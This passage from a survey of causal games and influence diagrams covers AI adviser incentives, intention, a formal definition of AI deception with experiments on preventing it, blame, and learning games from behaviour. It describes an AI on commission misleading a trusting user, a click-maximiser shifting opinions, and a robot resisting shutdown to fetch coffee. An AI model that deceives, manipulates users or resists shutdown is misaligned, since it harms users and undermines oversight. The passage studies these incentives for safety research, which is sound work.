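- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, and treats the other agent's actions as noise.
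- A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model the other agent is using.
- A level-l agent has beliefs about the other agent's models at level l − 1.

At any level above 0, the candidates can also include simple fixed rules that involve no beliefs or goals. Doshi and colleagues describe the diagram for one time step as a type of NID. They consider MAIDs and NIDs limited to static games that are played once. This is too strict for MAIDs, which can represent several moves in order, as in Tree Killer. However, MAIDs have no built-in way to update one agent's models of another.

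This updating takes a lot of computation. Suppose Bob knows that Alice gives rain a probability of 0.5 and that she will check a forecast that is right 80% of the time. Bob won't see the forecast, so after she checks it he needs two models of her, one with a belief of 0.8 and one with 0.2. Three independent forecasts produce eight possible histories. Some of these lead to the same belief, which leaves four models, with beliefs of about 0.98, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.02. In general, different histories lead to different beliefs, and the number of models grows exponentially. Ten initial models with six possible observations per step can become 10 × 6⁵ = 77,760 models after five steps.

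Doshi and colleagues keep the number of models constant by grouping those with similar beliefs and retaining a few representatives of each group. If Alice takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, the models with beliefs of 0.98 and 0.8 predict the same action, so Bob can merge them. Merging can cause errors near a threshold, because beliefs of 0.49 and 0.51 are close but lead to different actions. Doshi and colleagues bound the worst-case error for two agents and report that the method substantially reduced computation on two test problems.

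### Being unaware of a move

All these methods can represent an agent who assigns the wrong probability to a move, but an agent who has never thought of the move assigns it no probability at all. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, illustrates the difference with a short game. Alice can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or let Bob choose between an obvious option, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 2, and a clever one, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 3.

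If both know all the options, there is an equilibrium in which Alice passes and Bob takes the clever option. If Alice is unaware of the clever option, she expects 0 from passing, so she stops. She would also stop if she knew of the option but thought that Bob would choose it only 30% of the time, since passing would then be worth 0.6. But knowing of the option would let her plan for Bob choosing it, or raise her estimate if she learned more about him. An unaware Alice can do neither until something brings the option to her attention.

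Halpern and Rêgo represent such situations with a collection of game trees, one for the modeller and one for each version of the game that some player might have in mind. A version can leave out moves or whole players. At each decision, the model specifies which version the player believes in, and this can change during play. For example, if Alice passes, Bob might realise that he has a clever option.

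Beliefs about awareness can affect the outcome even if every player is aware of every option. Suppose Alice and Bob both know all the options, but Alice assigns probability p to Bob being unaware of the clever one. If Bob would take that option when aware of it, Alice's expected payoff from passing is 2(1 − p). She therefore stops if p is more than 1/2, and Alice gets 1 instead of 2 while Bob gets 1 instead of 3.

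A player's strategy in such a game can't be one complete plan, because nobody can plan for discovering a move they have never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate strategy for each version of the game the player might believe in. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best response within its version. To prove that such an equilibrium always exists, they join the game trees of all the versions under an initial chance move and treat the same person in different versions as different players.

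This excludes the random behaviour in Foxabbott and colleagues' example, but not every implausible equilibrium. For any p, there is an implausible equilibrium in which Alice stops because she expects Bob to take the obvious option even if he is aware. Bob then never has to choose, so his bad plan doesn't lower his payoff.

II-MAIDs can represent some unawareness, because an agent's subjective MAID can leave out another agent's options. But open-mindedness rules out agents who are unaware of their own options, since it requires each agent to believe in at least one MAID that contains the choices it will actually face.

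People may also suspect that there is an action they are unaware of. A country at war might believe that its enemy has a new weapon without knowing what it is, and could be more willing to negotiate as a result. Halpern and Rêgo represent the unknown action with a "virtual move", which leads to the player's best guess about what would follow. They compare this to a chess program that looks ahead a limited number of moves and then estimates the value of the position. If Alice suspects that Bob has some unknown option, and guesses that it would give her 1.5 and Bob more than 2, she should pass.

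## Causal games and the incentives of AI agents

How an AI system is rewarded affects whether users should trust its advice. Suppose a product is good with probability 0.4 and bad otherwise. An AI sees the quality and either recommends the product or doesn't. A user sees only the recommendation, then decides whether to buy. Buying is worth 1 to the user if the product is good and −1 if it is bad, and not buying is worth 0.

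### Two ways to reward an adviser

In the commission version of this game, the AI earns 1 for every purchase, and the user never buys in any equilibrium. If a recommendation made the user more likely to buy, the AI would recommend everything. Recommendations would then carry no information, so buying would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the user would do better not to buy. The same argument rules out the user being more likely to buy without a recommendation, so the user must buy with the same probability in both cases. That probability must be zero, because buying is worthwhile only if the product is good at least half the time, and this can't be true of both recommended and unrecommended products when only 40% of all products are good.

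In the shared-payoff version, the AI earns whatever the user earns. The game now has an equilibrium, worth 0.4 to each, in which the AI recommends exactly the good products and the user follows its advice. It also has an equilibrium worth 0, in which the AI recommends at random and the user ignores it.

In both versions, the graphical game has two vertices joined by an edge. The AI and the user each have four strategies, so the payoff tables hold 32 numbers, and only these numbers differ between the versions. In the MAID, arrows run from quality to recommendation to purchase, and from quality and purchase to the user's payoff. The AI's payoff has an arrow from purchase in both versions, but an arrow from quality only in the shared-payoff version. The MAID needs nine numbers in the shared-payoff version and seven in the other.

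Koller and Milch's relevance graph does not show this difference, because in both versions each decision relies on the other, as in the job market example. Finding out how the extra arrow affects the AI's incentives takes tests designed for that purpose, and most of these tests require the arrows to represent causes.

### Reading arrows as causes

The arrows in an ordinary MAID only have to fit the probabilities and show what agents observe. If good products tend to get good reviews, a modeller could draw an arrow from quality to reviews or, with suitable tables, from reviews to quality, and the probabilities would be the same. But the second diagram would wrongly imply that posting fake reviews could improve the product.

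A causal game, as Hammond and colleagues define it, is a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents use. This means that if someone outside the system sets a variable Y to the value y, all the other variables keep their tables. For any assignment of values with Y = y,

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ | do(Y = y)) = Π Pr(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

where the product leaves out Y's own table. The notation do(Y = y), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes setting a variable from observing it.

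The job market example shows why this matters. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, lazy workers skip university, hard-working ones go half the time, and the hiring system accepts all graduates and 80% of everyone else. Three similar questions about a worker's payoff then have different answers:

| Question | Probability that the worker is hard-working | Expected payoff |
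|---|---|---|
| Prediction: how well off is a worker who went to university? | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Intervention: what if someone sends a worker there without telling the system? | 1/2 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Counterfactual: what if a worker who didn't go had gone? | 1/3 | 5 − 5/3 ≈ 3.3 |

Going to university is evidence that a worker is hard-working only if the worker chose to go rather than being sent. The counterfactual combines reasoning from a choice with reasoning about an intervention, because we treat the worker's decision to stay away as evidence of laziness and then suppose that the worker was sent anyway.

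Counterfactual questions require a more detailed model, which Hammond and colleagues call a structural causal game. In this model, each variable is a fixed function of its parents and a private source of randomness. The modeller must also decide how an agent's random choices carry over to the counterfactual situation. Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent randomises separately for each possible observation and each decision rule it might use.

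Since a game can have several equilibria, a causal question usually has a set of answers. In another equilibrium of the job market, nobody goes to university, and the system may treat graduates in any way because there are none. The expected payoff of a worker sent to university could therefore be anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

### Mechanism variables

An intervention's effects depend on whether the agents know about it when they choose their strategies. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. If the hiring system doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps the rule from the equilibrium above, and workers' expected payoff is 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.75. If it does know, it no longer treats the lack of a degree as a sign of laziness. Hiring a random worker is worth 0.5 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the system hires everyone, and workers'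 expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

Hammond and colleagues represent both cases in one diagram by giving every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable. For a decision, this is the agent's decision rule, and for any other variable, it is the probability or payoff table. Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance attaches an imaginary parent of this kind to one decision at a time, whereas the extra parents are a permanent part of Hammond and colleagues' model.

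Arrows between mechanism variables show what agents take into account when choosing their rules. In the job market example, arrows run in both directions between the worker's rule and the system's rule, so this part of the diagram can contain cycles. A "rationality relation" specifies which rules an agent may choose given the mechanisms it takes into account. These are usually the best responses, but they can also be rules within ε of the best, to allow for agents that settle for a good enough result.

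An intervention that agents know about in advance acts on mechanism variables and affects the rules they choose, while a surprise intervention acts on the ordinary variables after the agents have fixed their rules.

Hammond and colleagues apply this to a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. In their model, each of two firms pays £206 to supply a policy worth £296 to a customer. Switching firms costs a customer £38, and 28% of customers never switch. Without the ban, both firms charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. They find that with the ban, one firm charges all its customers £288 and the other £250, which leaves customers about £29 worse off on average.

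However, these prices are not an equilibrium. If the first firm's mobile customers stay, the second firm can win them all with a £1 price cut. If they leave, the first firm can keep them with the same cut. The model is a good example of how to pose such a question, but this answer is unreliable.

### Interventions that only some agents know about

An intervention may also be known to only some agents. A worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, build all interventions from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They prove that one can always order these operations so that each agent chooses its rule when the game is as that agent believes it to be. In this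 example, one adds the job offer, lets the worker choose, removes the offer, adds the quotas, lets the firm choose, and finally restores the offer.

One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Someone then tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game as Alice understands it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. If she picks one of these equilibria at random and Bob still defects, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

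This result depends on Alice assuming that Bob has heard the same news. If she knew he hadn't, she would expect him to defect and would defect too.

Interventions can also model commitment. When an agent commits to a decision rule before the others choose, this amounts to publicly fixing its mechanism variable. Mishra and colleagues give an example in which this raises the committing agent's payoff from 2 to 3.

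In the commission version of the product example, commitment makes a bigger difference. Suppose the AI's owner publishes a binding rule to recommend every good product and 60% of the bad ones. The AI then recommends 76% of all products (the 40% that are good and another 36% that are bad), so slightly more than half of its recommendations are good. Following the advice gains the user 0.04 on average, so the user buys, and the AI earns 0.76 instead of nothing. The rule has to be binding because, once the user trusts the AI, it would earn more by recommending everything.

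### Four kinds of incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, the single-agent version of causal games, to predict what a system will do if its training makes it good at its objective. They consider one agent with one decision D and ask four questions about another variable X:

| Concept | Question about X | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
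| Value of information | Could the agent do better by observing X before deciding? | With an arrow from X to D, X is a useful observation |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to changes in X? | A directed path from X to D remains after deleting the arrows from useless observations |
| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could set X? | A directed path from X to the agent's payoff remains after the same deletions |
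| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent affect its payoff by influencing X? | A directed path runs from D through X to the agent's payoff |

An observation is useless in this sense if the decision D and the other observations d-separate it from every part of the agent's payoff that D can affect. The test for value of information applies only to variables that are not downstream of D.

Let U be the agent's payoff, and let U(X_d) be what that payoff would be if the variable X behaved as though the agent had chosen d, while everything else followed the agent's actual choice. Formally, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, U(X_d) and U have different expected values for some d, given what the agent has observed.

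Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests, like the test for strategic relevance, are sound and complete. A negative result therefore rules out the incentive, while a positive result shows only that it is possible.

To apply the tests to the recommending AI, one treats the user's rule as fixed:

| | Commission version | Shared-payoff version |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information for quality | No | Possible |
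| Response incentive on quality | No | Possible |
| Value of control for quality | No | Possible |
| Instrumental control incentive on quality | No | No |
| Instrumental control incentive on purchase | Possible | Possible |

The extra arrow in the shared-payoff version accounts for all the differences. In the commission version, quality affects the AI's payoff only through the AI's recommendation, so the AI has no reason to look at quality. It may still have a reason to influence the purchase. For example, if the user buys whatever the AI recommends, the AI's best policy is to recommend everything, which earns it 1. If the user instead acted as though the AI had recommended nothing, the AI's payoff would fall to 0.

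A response incentive can be desirable, as when the variable is a shutdown button, or undesirable, as when it is an applicant's race. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects later grades, and gender has no effect. There is a response incentive on race, because race affects the prediction through the school, but none on gender.

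The value of information would be misleading here. Once the system knows the school, knowing an applicant's race would not improve its predictions, yet every optimal policy makes predictions that would change if the applicant's race were different. If the university hides the school from the system, learning an applicant's race would improve its predictions, but the system no longer has an incentive to respond to race. Everitt and colleagues therefore use the response incentive to test for counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a protected attribute would not change the decision.

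Their other main example is a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It might promote posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which removes the path through the user's changed opinions. This works only if the separate model accurately predicts the original user's behaviour and hasn't learned the effects of earlier posts.

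### What carries over to several agents

Everitt and colleagues' tests cover one agent with one decision, and Hammond and colleagues leave the extension to several agents for future work. In a game with several agents, the tests still apply to an agent with a single decision if the other agents' decision rules are fixed, because those agents' decisions then become chance variables. If a test finds no incentive, that result holds whatever the fixed rules are.

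Positive results are less informative, because the other agents may not adopt rules that produce the incentive. In the commission version, the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on the purchase, but in equilibrium the user never buys, so the AI can't influence the purchase. In the shared-payoff version, there is a response incentive on quality if the user follows the AI's advice, but not if the user ignores it. One therefore has to ask whether an incentive exists in some equilibrium or in all of them.

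Negative results can also fail if other agents adapt. In the commission version, quality has no value of information for the AI when the user's rule is fixed. But if the AI's owner can commit to a rule, the AI can earn 0.76 by seeing the quality. An AI that couldn't see it would earn nothing, because its recommendations would give the user no information.

More information can also hurt an agent if other agents know that it has the information, as Hammond and colleagues note. For an agent acting alone, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. In the earlier game about two films, both spouses going to *Wondrous Love* is an equilibrium if they choose simultaneously, and it gives the husband 2. If he sees his wife's choice first, he will want to join her wherever she goes. Knowing this, she picks *Lethal Weapon*, and he gets only 1.

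Hammond and colleagues apply two of the single-agent tests to an "assistance game", a proposed design for safe AI in which a human and a robot share rewards but only the human knows what these depend on. They consider the point where only the robot's last decision is left. The robot sees the human's actions, which are influenced by the human's preferences, so it has a response incentive on those preferences. It also has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. The designers would want both incentives, but the analysis doesn't cover how the human might act earlier to teach the robot.

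### Intention and deception

An AI might affect something without intending to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as having intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because guaranteeing its destruction would not make leaving the garage alone any more attractive.

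The graphical test for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, namely whether a path runs from the decision through the outcome to the agent's payoff. The definition of intention therefore includes intermediate steps. If a robot can fetch coffee only by resisting attempts to switch it off, and it succeeds, it intended to resist.

Intention also depends on the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who plans to murder his uncle and, on the way there, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. For AI systems whose beliefs are unknown, Ward and colleagues offer a second definition based only on behaviour, and they apply it to language models and reinforcement learning agents. The two definitions agree if the agent would still choose optimally when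 its environment changed, and if it adjusts its behaviour only to gain utility. Both definitions cover only a single decision.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli, uses intention to define deception in structural causal games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definition. S deceives T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

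1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Sahbane and colleagues test this on a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. T sees this choice but not S's strength, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S then gets 2 by defending, whereas it would get 1 by retreating and being attacked. A weak S deceives T in this equilibrium, because S intends to prevent an attack and T acts as though it had seen that S was strong.

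S always defends, so seeing its own strength does not change what it does. Under the definition of belief, S therefore has no belief about whether it is strong or weak, even though it can see which it is. S satisfies the third condition because it lacks this belief, not because it knows that the proposition is false.

Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways to prevent deception during training. Path-specific objectives delete the arrow from S's decision to T's, so that S learns as though it couldn't influence T. Shielding checks each new policy for deception and keeps the old policy if the new one fails.

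Both methods made S honest in the war game. In a second game, S could earn a reward only by influencing T's decision, so it learned nothing with the arrow deleted, while shielding found the best honest policy. However, shielding needs an honest policy to start from, and the program checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. T's policy was also fixed, so T couldn't become more sceptical.

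In the commission version of the product example, whether the AI deceives the user, T, depends on whether T can adapt. A user who always follows recommendations is deceived about every bad product and loses 0.2 on average. In equilibrium, a user who can adapt never buys, so the AI does not deceive them.

### Blame and responsibility

Hammond and colleagues also adapt a measure of blame from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. It multiplies how much an action raises the probability of harm by a factor that allows for the cost of acting differently. If the alternative would cost the agent C, this factor is

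(S − C)/S

where the modeller chooses S to reflect how much costs should count as an excuse. For an AI on commission whose user follows its advice, always recommending raises the probability of buying a bad product from 0 to 0.6. Never recommending would cost the AI its payoff of 1. With S = 2, the degree of blame is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. With a very large S, lost commission is hardly an excuse, and the blame approaches 0.6.

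Responsibility can also belong to a group. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) converts causal models into concurrent game structures, which are graphs of states where each combination of the agents' actions leads to a next state. In one example, a car has a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver and the detector act first, then the assistant decides whether to brake. With an obstacle ahead, the detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes and the car avoids a collision. Switching off either the detector or the assistant would have led to a collision, so each is a cause of the safe outcome.

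Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. The group must be the smallest one with such a strategy, since a group can still prevent the outcome after a bystander is added. This result links a definition of responsibility based on causes to one based on what agents could have done. Their model has no payoffs, so it can show who could have prevented an outcome such as a collision, but not who had an incentive to.

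### Objections

All these methods require someone to supply the causal graph, and a missing arrow can reverse the conclusion. For example, if the AI loses its commission when buyers return bad products, quality affects its payoff and honest advice becomes an equilibrium. Everitt and colleagues reply that many of the arrows follow from how designers build the system and its objective. This is a good answer for arrows into the AI's reward, but not for claims about how posts change people's opinions. Researchers have also tried to discover agents and causal graphs from data.

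Another objection is that a trained system may not maximise any known utility function. Incentive analysis shows what the objective rewards, but a system may fail to learn this or may learn something else. Rationality relations can represent agents that are only approximately optimal, and Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition avoids assumptions about the system's internals. But neither guarantees that a system with no incentive to control a variable will leave it unchanged. Even an optimal policy may change a variable as a side effect, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes side effects.

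The graphical tests also don't measure the strength of an incentive. Suppose the AI earns the user's payoff plus a commission *c* on each purchase. For every positive *c*, the graph is the same as in the shared-payoff version. With *c* = 0.5, persuading the user to buy a bad product is worth −0.5 to the AI, so honest advice is still an equilibrium. With *c* = 1.5, it is worth 0.5, so the AI wants the user to buy everything, and the user never buys. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Adding numbers to the graph and solving the game overcomes it, but Mishra and colleagues note that answering causal questions about games is intractable in general.

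### Where other formats work better

Causal games are a poor choice for large numbers of nearly identical agents. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each choose one of three roads, and a robot's delay depends only on how many others choose the same road. In a causal game, every robot's decision has an arrow to every robot's payoff, so the incentive tests show only that each robot might affect all the others. An action-graph game shows that only the number of robots on each road matters, and it is far smaller than the causal game, as in the earlier example of drivers choosing lanes.

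Causal games also assume that the agents know the game's structure and parameters. Suppose the AI works on commission, but the user believes it shares the user's payoff and gives honest advice. The user follows the recommendations, expecting to gain 0.4 on average. If the AI knows this, it recommends everything, and the user loses 0.2. A network of influence diagrams can represent this with one block for the real game and another for the game the user believes they are playing. An incomplete-information MAID can also represent the user's mistaken belief, just as it can represent the AI that mistakes an honesty test for a capability test.

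## Learning the game and its agents from behaviour

The methods described so far assume that someone has written the game down before analysing it. Nobody has the payoff tables for a hundred senators or a trained AI system, and there may be only a record of what the players did. The problem is then to infer from that behaviour who affects whom, what each agent wants and, in some systems, which parts are agents.

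### Different payoffs, same behaviour

Even with two players and two actions each, choices don't reveal what the players want. Suppose the wife in the film example gets 3 more whenever her husband goes to *Wondrous Love*, whatever she does herself:

| | Husband: *Lethal Weapon* | Husband: *Wondrous Love* |
|---|---|---|
| Wife: *Lethal Weapon* | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Wife: *Wondrous Love* | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |

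The extra 3 doesn't depend on her own choice, so it never changes which film is better for her. She still gains 2 by joining him at *Lethal Weapon* and 1 by joining him at *Wondrous Love*, so all the equilibria, pure and mixed, stay the same. But the couple used to disagree about the best outcome, and now both would most like to be at *Wondrous Love* together. We therefore can't tell from equilibrium play, however much of it we observe, whether they have a conflict of interest.

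If every payoff in a game is zero, every combination of actions is an equilibrium, so the game fits any data. Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, therefore look for a game whose equilibria include the observed actions but few others.

### Learning a graphical game from votes

Honorio and Ortiz use linear influence games, a type of graphical game that Mohammad Irfan and Ortiz introduced. Each player i chooses xᵢ = +1 (yes) or −1 (no) and receives

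uᵢ = xᵢ × (Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ − bᵢ)

The weight wᵢⱼ is player j's influence on player i, and bᵢ is a threshold. Suppose a senator gives weight 2 to the party leader and −1 to a rival, with a threshold of 0.5. If the leader votes yes and the rival no, the bracket equals 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the senator votes yes. If both vote no, it equals −1.5, so the senator votes no.

Votes alone don't determine these weights, or even the graph. Honorio and Ortiz give three games with three players and thresholds of zero. In the first, player 2 copies player 1, and player 3 copies player 2. In the second, players 2 and 3 both copy player 1. In the third, each player is influenced by the other two. All three have the same two pure equilibria, unanimous yes and unanimous no.

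The most one can hope to learn is therefore the set of pure equilibria. Honorio and Ortiz assume that each observation is an equilibrium with probability q, and that all equilibria are equally likely. Otherwise it is one of the remaining combinations, again with equal probability. If n players have E equilibria, then

Pr(x) = q/E if x is an equilibrium, and (1 − q)/(2ⁿ − E) if not

Suppose three players vote 100 times and are unanimous 90 times. With q = 0.9, a game whose only equilibria are the two unanimous votes gives each of them a probability of 0.45 and every other result about 0.017. The all-zero game gives every result a probability of 1/8. The average log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, is −1.13 for the game with two equilibria and −2.08 for the all-zero game. Maximising the likelihood therefore penalises games for equilibria that never appear in the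 data.

Counting the equilibria of a large game is NP-hard, so Honorio and Ortiz simplify the problem by concentrating on making the observed votes equilibria. They justify this by proving that games with randomly drawn weights usually have very few equilibria relative to the number of possible combinations of votes. They use logistic regression to predict each player's vote from the others' votes. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many weights to zero, which favours games with few arrows. A version that fits all the players at once usually did best.

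In a test with four players, four true equilibria and q set to 0.9, 50 observations were enough to recover the equilibria exactly. Honorio and Ortiz also applied the method to US Senate votes, counting abstentions as votes against. They compared models on samples of 20 senators so that they could count the equilibria, using three sessions with 613, 380 and 215 votes. The games predicted unseen votes better than Ising models, which are standard probability models for correlated yes-or-no variables.

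Most of the games learned for all 100 senators had between 100,000 and a million equilibria, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations of votes. In games learned from votes between 1989 and 2010, estimated influence was stronger within parties than between them, and influence between parties declined over time.

These weights don't necessarily measure influence. Two senators who follow the same party instructions will seem to influence each other, because each one's vote predicts the other's. In one learned graph, Barack Obama directly influences only one other senator, and Honorio and Ortiz suggest this is because he and the other presidential candidates were busy campaigning. But different graphs can have the same equilibria, so the missing arrows may not need an explanation. Honorio and Ortiz say that finding the true direct influences would take controlled experiments.

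The same problem affects a later use of these games. Irfan and Ortiz looked for the most influential senators. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) describes these as a small group whose votes leave every other senator with only one choice. In the game where players 2 and 3 both copy player 1, player 3 alone would qualify because a yes from player 3 is compatible only with a unanimous yes, even though forcing player 3 to vote yes would not change anyone else's vote.

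### How many observations are enough

Ghoshal and Honorio prove that this kind of regression can recover the exact set of pure equilibria from a number of observations proportional to k² log n, where n is the number of players and k is the largest number of players who influence any one player. They also prove that every method needs at least on the order of k log n observations. Going from 100 players to 10,000 only doubles both figures, while doubling k quadruples the first figure.

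The k² figure is optimistic for Honorio and Ortiz's noise model. If q is a constant such as 0.9, Ghoshal and Honorio's theorem gives k⁴ log n, so doubling k multiplies the number of observations by 16. The theorem gives k² log n under that model only when each equilibrium is at most a constant factor more likely than it would be by chance. It also requires that, at each equilibrium, every player would lose at least some minimum amount by deviating.

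The guarantee gets worse when there is very little noise. The data then consist of a few equilibria repeated many times, and the players' actions are so closely correlated that the regression can't separate their effects.

The earlier *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games* (Honorio, 2016) seems to contradict these figures. It states that any method needs on the order of kn log² n observations when k is small. By that formula, going from 100 players to 10,000 multiplies the requirement by 400. The two results can't both hold for the same class of games and noise, but Ghoshal and Honorio's extra assumptions may account for the difference.

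### When payoffs are visible

Payoff data make the problem much easier. The wife's payoff from a single evening when she went to *Lethal Weapon* and her husband went to *Wondrous Love* would distinguish the two versions of their game, because it would be 0 in one and 3 in the other.

Duong, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Learning Graphical Game Models* (2009), consider data that include both the players' actions and their payoffs, for example from a simulator. For any candidate set of neighbours, they estimate a player's payoff by averaging over all observations in which the player and those neighbours took the same actions. They then look for the set with the smallest average squared error. They limit the number of neighbours because adding one never increases this error, so the method could otherwise connect every player to every other.

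The tests compared an exact search with faster methods, including a greedy one that repeatedly adds whichever neighbour reduces the error most. They used randomly generated games with two actions per player, on random graphs and stars with 10 players and on trees with 13. When the data covered every combination of actions, the greedy method was nearly as accurate as the exact search and much faster, but the exact search was clearly better when the data contained only a small sample of combinations.

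Duong and colleagues argue that with complete, noise-free data on a directed game, the greedy method adds only true neighbours until it has found them all. An exception is a game in which a player gets 1 if two neighbours choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Knowing only one neighbour's action doesn't help to predict the payoff, so adding either neighbour alone doesn't reduce the error, and the greedy method can miss both. Payoffs drawn at random, as in the tests, almost never have this pattern.

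The choice of representation affects how much data is needed to learn a game. In the earlier example of ten drivers and three lanes, someone who knows that only the number of drivers in each lane matters can use an action-graph game with 30 unknown payoffs, and can observe them all in 17 rounds if they can tell the drivers where to go. Without knowing that only the numbers matter, they would have to fill in a graphical game's tables, which requires observing all 59,049 combinations of choices.

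### Inferring beliefs and preferences

In an influence diagram, an agent's choice depends on both its beliefs and its preferences, so an observer can use the choice as evidence about either. Milch and Koller's *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* is about this kind of reasoning, which is difficult because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choice.

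In Tree Killer, Bob should pay 2 to treat a sick tree, because treatment raises its chance of survival by 0.6 and the tree is worth 10 to him. If he doesn't call the doctor, he may value the tree at only 3, which makes treatment worth 1.8, or he may believe that treatment raises the chance of survival by only 0.1, which makes it worth 1. He may instead have made a mistake.

Suppose an observer starts with probabilities of 0.8 for the original Bob, 0.1 for a Bob who cares little about the tree and 0.1 for a Bob who distrusts doctors. Each makes the choice that is best by his own lights 90% of the time:

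| | Before | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Cares little about the tree | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Distrusts doctors | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Further refusals would rule out the original Bob but never separate the other two. Varying the doctor's fee would show the most that Bob is willing to pay, but that amount depends on the value of the tree multiplied by the improvement he expects. The observer needs to see Bob make another choice that depends on only one of these. For example, a tree might be certain to die unless Bob pays 5 to move it, and certain to live if he does. He should then pay if he values the tree at 10 but not if he values it at 3.

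Suryadi and Gmytrasiewicz (1999), in *Learning Models of Other Agents Using Influence Diagrams*, use an influence diagram to learn from observations how another agent makes decisions. *Learning Behaviors in Agents Systems with Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* applies the same general idea to recordings of strategy video games, so that experts do not have to write models of the other players by hand. Gal and Pfeffer's rock-paper-scissors player had the narrower task of learning only the probabilities of models it already had.

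### Discovering agents

Experiments can reveal what passive observation can't. Suppose someone orders the husband to follow his wife to whichever film she picks. She would choose *Lethal Weapon* with the original payoffs, because it gives her 2 instead of 1, but *Wondrous Love* with the changed payoffs, because it gives her 4 instead of 2.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use experiments of this kind to find out which variables are decisions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if customers became more sensitive to them. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, even if it stops the water, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

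Their method uses mechanism variables, which specify how each ordinary variable depends on its parents. The main steps are as follows:

1. Hold all the variables but two fixed and vary one of those two. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair, including mechanisms.
2. For each arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, cut W off from everything it affects. Check whether V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's. If so, W matters for its own sake.
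3. Cut V off from everything it affects instead. If V's mechanism stops responding, V was adapting because of its consequences. Label an arrow "terminal" if it passes both tests.
4. Every terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. Decisions and utilities that are connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Changing either probability changes the mouse's best choice:

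| Setting | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the mouse has learned about the change, it switches from right to left in both cases. The experimenter therefore draws arrows to the mouse's decision rule from the mechanisms for its position and for getting the cheese.

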